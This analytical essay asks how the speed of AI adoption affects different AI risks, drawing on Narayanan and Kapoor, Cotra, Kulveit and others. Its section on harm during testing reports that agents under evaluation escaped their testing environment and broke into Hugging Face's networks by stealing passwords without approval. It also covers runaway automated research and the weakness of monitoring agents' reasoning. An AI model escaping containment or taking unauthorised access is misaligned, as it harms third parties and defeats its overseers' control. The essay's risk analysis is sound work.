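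Cotra's milestone explicitly includes diffusion. If AI could build and maintain power stations but people still did that work, the AI population would not count as self-sufficient. She considers this "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI had the abilities. Her reasons are that the industry is keen on new technology, is not heavily regulated, and could buy or build the parts of its supply chain that lag behind.

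The milestone therefore requires fast adoption in one supply chain, which is much easier to believe than fast adoption everywhere. Fast adoption in that supply chain is still a demanding assumption, because it includes mines and power stations, where equipment is expensive and permits take time. Cotra also warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions, because AI might take control while it still depends on people for physical work.

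Narayanan and Kapoor plan a warning system that would cover only the capability premise. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, and want it to detect when agents cross the capability thresholds for "transformative real-world impacts" in various fields. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they call these thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for such impacts. They add that crossing them would test their own claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. For example, if an agent passed the threshold for legal work in 2028 and law firms had hardly changed by 2033, the slow-diffusion view would have passed a serious test.

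The premises about access and authority determine how much a slow-diffusion forecast matters to each risk.

| Risk | Who would have to use the AI | What slow diffusion would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | A small group | Little to delay attackers, but it might delay defenders |
| Harm during testing | The developer | Nothing |
| Runaway AI research | One company | Very little |
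| People gradually lose influence over society | Most firms and governments | Postpone the harm, perhaps without preventing it |
| Many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses | Many different users | Postpone some of the harms |
| Sudden mass unemployment | Most employers in some occupation, within a few years | Prevent it |
| One country's decisive lead | That country's army or industry | Prevent it, unless a narrow use is enough |

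### Misuse by a few people

A common way to try to prevent misuse is to train AI models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will never work reliably, because a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. They give the example of a criminal who wants to trick a company's employee by email. The criminal needs a model to search social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details, and write a persuasive message. A marketing department might request each of these tasks too, and only the criminal's own software contains the whole plan.

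They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and web browsers. For biological weapons, they recommend screening synthetic biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information. These defences would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

In their response to Thompson in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But in the early days of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect another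 rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

The risk argument then depends on whether hospitals can protect themselves against a new AI ability before criminals can download it, regardless of how AI affects productivity. By one estimate, freely downloadable models are only months behind the most capable ones, so hospitals may have only months before criminals can get the ability and nobody can withdraw it. Someone who expects AI to take forty years to transform the economy has no reason to expect hospitals to act that quickly.

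### Harm during a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a company with a platform for sharing AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) recounts that the agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's internal testing environment to reach the internet and then Hugging Face, without any human knowing or approving. They did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models at both companies had escaped internal testing and hacked other companies.

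The damage seems to have been small. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently related to tests of hacking ability. It found no sign that they had altered its public models or software. But the break-in happened before any release, so it did not depend on customers adopting anything.

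Recorded Future, a security company, replies that OpenAI failed to control its agents. The agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attacks, such as stealing passwords and abusing trusted connections, although this was the first known case in which a model apparently carried out a whole cyberattack by itself. The software engineer Martin Fowler, in *Fragments* (2026), compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory and similarly concludes that the companies had not put sufficient controls in place.

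This reply fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can limit AI's power by limiting its access. Better isolation would probably have prevented the incident. But OpenAI knew that it was testing agents for hacking ability, had good reason to isolate them, and still failed to. A fault that engineers know how to fix can still cause a catastrophe if they find it too late. Nobody had given the agents authority over Hugging Face's computers, so the authority premise has to cover access that AI takes as well as access that people grant.

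### Automated research inside one company

AI research is the clearest case of a use of AI that could have large effects even if almost nobody outside one company adopts it. AI labs say they are well on the way to automating it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

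These claims are about how much of the work AI does. A runaway process requires something more, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show with a simple model. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computation to train an equally capable AI. If *A* rises by 1%, this affects how much researchers add to *A* each year in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. With the number of researchers and computers held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

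*s* + (*r* × *c*) > 1.

Here *s* is the direct effect, in per cent, of a 1% rise in *A* on the yearly improvement. *c* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in *A* raises AI's capability, and *r* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capability raises the yearly improvement.

If *s* is 0.4, *c* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so each round of progress adds proportionally less than the last and growth slows, even though AI is helping. If AI becomes twice as useful for research, *r* rises to 1 and the sum to 1.2, so progress speeds up by itself. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that *s* alone is well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find.

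The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In this model, the explosion may not follow. Research might need more computing power for experiments than the company has, more data, or human judgement that AI lacks. Any of these would reduce *r* or *c* as AI improved.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if one more point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough and think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the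 near future. To make this easier to judge, they ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a company might keep its human researchers after AI could do their work as well and as cheaply, because of regulation or slow diffusion. This is possible, but AI companies are among the least likely to do this. Their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities is a better reason for doubt. AI might become extremely good at improving its scores on AI research tasks without becoming much better at, say, running a business or designing a vaccine. Progress inside the laboratory could then accelerate with little effect outside it.

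The restated argument has four premises: one company will automate its research, the acceleration will sustain itself, the resulting abilities will be broad enough to be dangerous, and outsiders will learn of this too late to respond. Evidence that insurers and hospitals adopt AI slowly is almost irrelevant to all four.

### Harm that builds up through slow adoption

Other risks depend on very wide adoption but not on its speed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden jump in AI's capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AI to seize power. According to the paper, these systems serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot function without human work and thought. The second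 reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society where it didn't apply.

Firms pay people to work, and people spend their pay on things they want, so firms produce those things. In the US, pay for labour makes up about 60% of output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers. Competition pushes firms to hand work to AI, since a firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide. People also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, so firms find fewer qualified people and rely on AI even more.

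Economic statistics might look excellent throughout the transformation. People could live comfortably on dividends or government payments while having less and less say in what the economy produced. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

Culture has so far depended on people in a similar way. A custom or ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most cultural material, an idea could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed an erratic personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. After a few lines of prompting,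 even other companies' models could imitate it.

States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this is an important reason governments educated people and gave them political rights. A government that raised most of its money from taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens' goodwill. It might also have AI that could monitor and influence them.

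None of these mechanisms requires speed, but the argument does need to explain why people wouldn't see what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system weakens the defences of the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend part of the profit on persuading voters and politicians to allow more replacement.

The economic mechanism works only if human labour becomes unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into work such as specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They quote Karen Levy's description of how truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, look after the freight, talk to customers and do paperwork, so automating motorway driving would leave much of the job. If this pattern continues, firms will still need people, and the mechanism will not work. The two sides disagree here more about what AI will eventually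 be able to do than about when it will be able to do it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and so imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people interpret new technologies, form movements for and against them, and sometimes reverse their course.

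This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. The risk remains, however, because strikes work only while employers need workers, and boycotts only while companies need human customers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will gradually lose these means of resistance, so they would have to resist early. Jedlička doesn't expect an orderly correction either. He thinks the expectation of extremely powerful AI could, on its own, cause a sudden social rupture, which he calls a "social singularity", much as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail.

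*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe. In accumulative risk, many lesser harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse, whereas in decisive risk a superintelligent AI causes one overwhelming event. In the paper's scenario for 2040, manipulation has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are full of security holes, surveillance has destroyed trust, and the economy is unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response.

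Her scenario does include some rapid change. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and firms have adopted AI too quickly for workers to retrain. A reader who expects AI to spread slowly can reject that part and still accept the parts about manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks.

The main objection to Kasirzadeh's account is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that a shock can spread worldwide, but it gives little support to the claim that recovery would be impossible, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor also take this kind of risk very seriously but think it unlikely to be existential.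 They add that her account relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about what companies do in the ordinary pursuit of profit.

### Harm that requires a short lag

Some familiar fears, such as mass layoffs, do depend on speed, and people who raise them should say so. Suppose a country has a million accountants, of whom 40,000 retire or change careers each year. If AI takes over their work evenly across 25 years, 40,000 posts disappear each year and firms need not dismiss anyone, although the profession is still closed to young people. If AI takes over the work in five years, 200,000 posts disappear each year, so firms dismiss 160,000 people a year, or 800,000 in all.

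A forecast of mass unemployment should therefore be conditional. Many people will be unemployed at once if employers can replace most workers in an occupation within about five years of the AI becoming available and those workers need longer than that to find comparable jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first condition, so they think Amodei's warnings of an imminent collapse in office employment are unlikely to come true.

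The fear that one country will gain a decisive lead also depends on the lag. Suppose two rival countries get the same AI six months apart and adopt it at the same pace. The first country is always six months ahead, but when adoption is slow, very little changes in six months. In the model where adoption climbs from 10% to 90% in 5 years in a fast world and 40 years in a slow one, the largest gap between the two countries would be about 11 percentage points in the fast world and 1.4 points in the slow one.

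An advantage of 1.4 points in the use of AI across an economy is unlikely to decide a conflict. A single military use might decide one, for example by letting one country disable the other's communications, and an army could perhaps adopt it within weeks. The relevant lag would then be the time the army takes to adopt AI rather than the time the whole economy takes. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay offers little guidance here because it leaves out military AI. They do observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose accidents mostly harmed the countries that built them.

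### Speed compared with response

For most of these risks, no rate of adoption is fast or slow in itself. Suppose that banks let AI make 10% of their lending decisions when legislators first notice a problem. The share rises by 3 percentage points a year, and a law takes eight years to draft, pass and come into force. By the time the law binds anyone, delegation has grown by

3 points a year × 8 years = 24 points,

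from 10% to 34%. If the share had risen by 12 points a year and the law had taken two years, delegation would have grown by the same 24 points. A slow change with a slow legislature can leave a country just as far behind as a fast change with a fast one.

The calculation also gives legislators a deadline for starting work. Suppose banks dismiss their last experienced loan officers, who are hard to replace, when AI makes 30% of loan decisions. Legislators would have to start when the share was only 6%, before they had noticed anything wrong. Slow adoption gives them years to act, but it also makes the problem look small when they need to start.

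Slow adoption helps most when people can see a harm, trace it to its cause and undo it. If a bank's AI wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, a regulator can compare its decisions with those of other banks, identify the fault and order the bank to reconsider. Slow adoption then reveals mistakes while few people are affected. But if AI slowly makes public debate more hostile, researchers may argue for decades about whether AI is responsible, as they still do about social media. Even obvious harms can go unaddressed, as when car manufacturers did not have to answer for safety in the early decades despite visible crashes. And if a harm is permanent, people cannot undo it even if they see it clearly afterwards.

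Laws can make harms more visible, but they may miss unfamiliar ones. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. It mentions two other cases from 2026, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

### How resilience fits each risk

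Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They prefer it to nonproliferation, meaning restrictions on who may have powerful AI, because such restrictions fail completely once somebody steals or copies a model. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide resilience policies into four groups:

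- general protection for things that AI might weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- better foundations for policy, such as research on risks, transparency from developers and technical expertise in government
- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as the open release of models

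They hope that everyone can agree on the first three groups, and recommend cautious use of the last, with readiness to change course.

Resilience is best suited to misuse, because defenders can prepare without knowing who will attack. The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence against restricting access. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones, because the US government had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. Some critics of the normal-technology view accept this part of it. The critic oliviahelens rejects the label "normal" but agrees that countries must not slow down their own defences. Resilience is difficult to carry out, however. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it requires many public bodies to work together, and that the US federal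 government is not well known for this.

The danger during tests or automated research begins inside the developer's own computers, where better email filters would do little. Transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and tight limits on what the agents can reach matter more there. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be ringing alarm bells* (2026) reports security experts' advice that companies treat AI agents much like employees who might turn against them. It also warns that reading an agent's written reasoning, a common way to monitor it, may not be a very effective defence. If automated research produced something dangerous, releasing models openly could make matters worse, since nobody could recall it.

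A slow loss of influence is the hardest case for resilience, because people usually plan for shocks. In the story about the electricity grid, the power never fails, so there is no emergency to respond to. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their guide that they should have stressed resilience against diffuse risks more clearly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to happen after AI's release, by managing how it enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

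Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how much influence people still have, but they write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of that influence. A government could set thresholds for action in advance, for example by requiring banks to keep training loan officers once AI made 5% of lending decisions. It would not need to know whether that share would reach 30% in two years or in ten.

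For harms that require a short lag, a government can prepare a response now and use it only if the lag is short. For example, it could pass a law that extends unemployment benefits and pays for retraining whenever dismissals in any occupation exceed, say, 10% in a year. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the law will cost almost nothing. If it spreads in five years, the accountants who lose their jobs will get help without waiting eight years for legislators to act.
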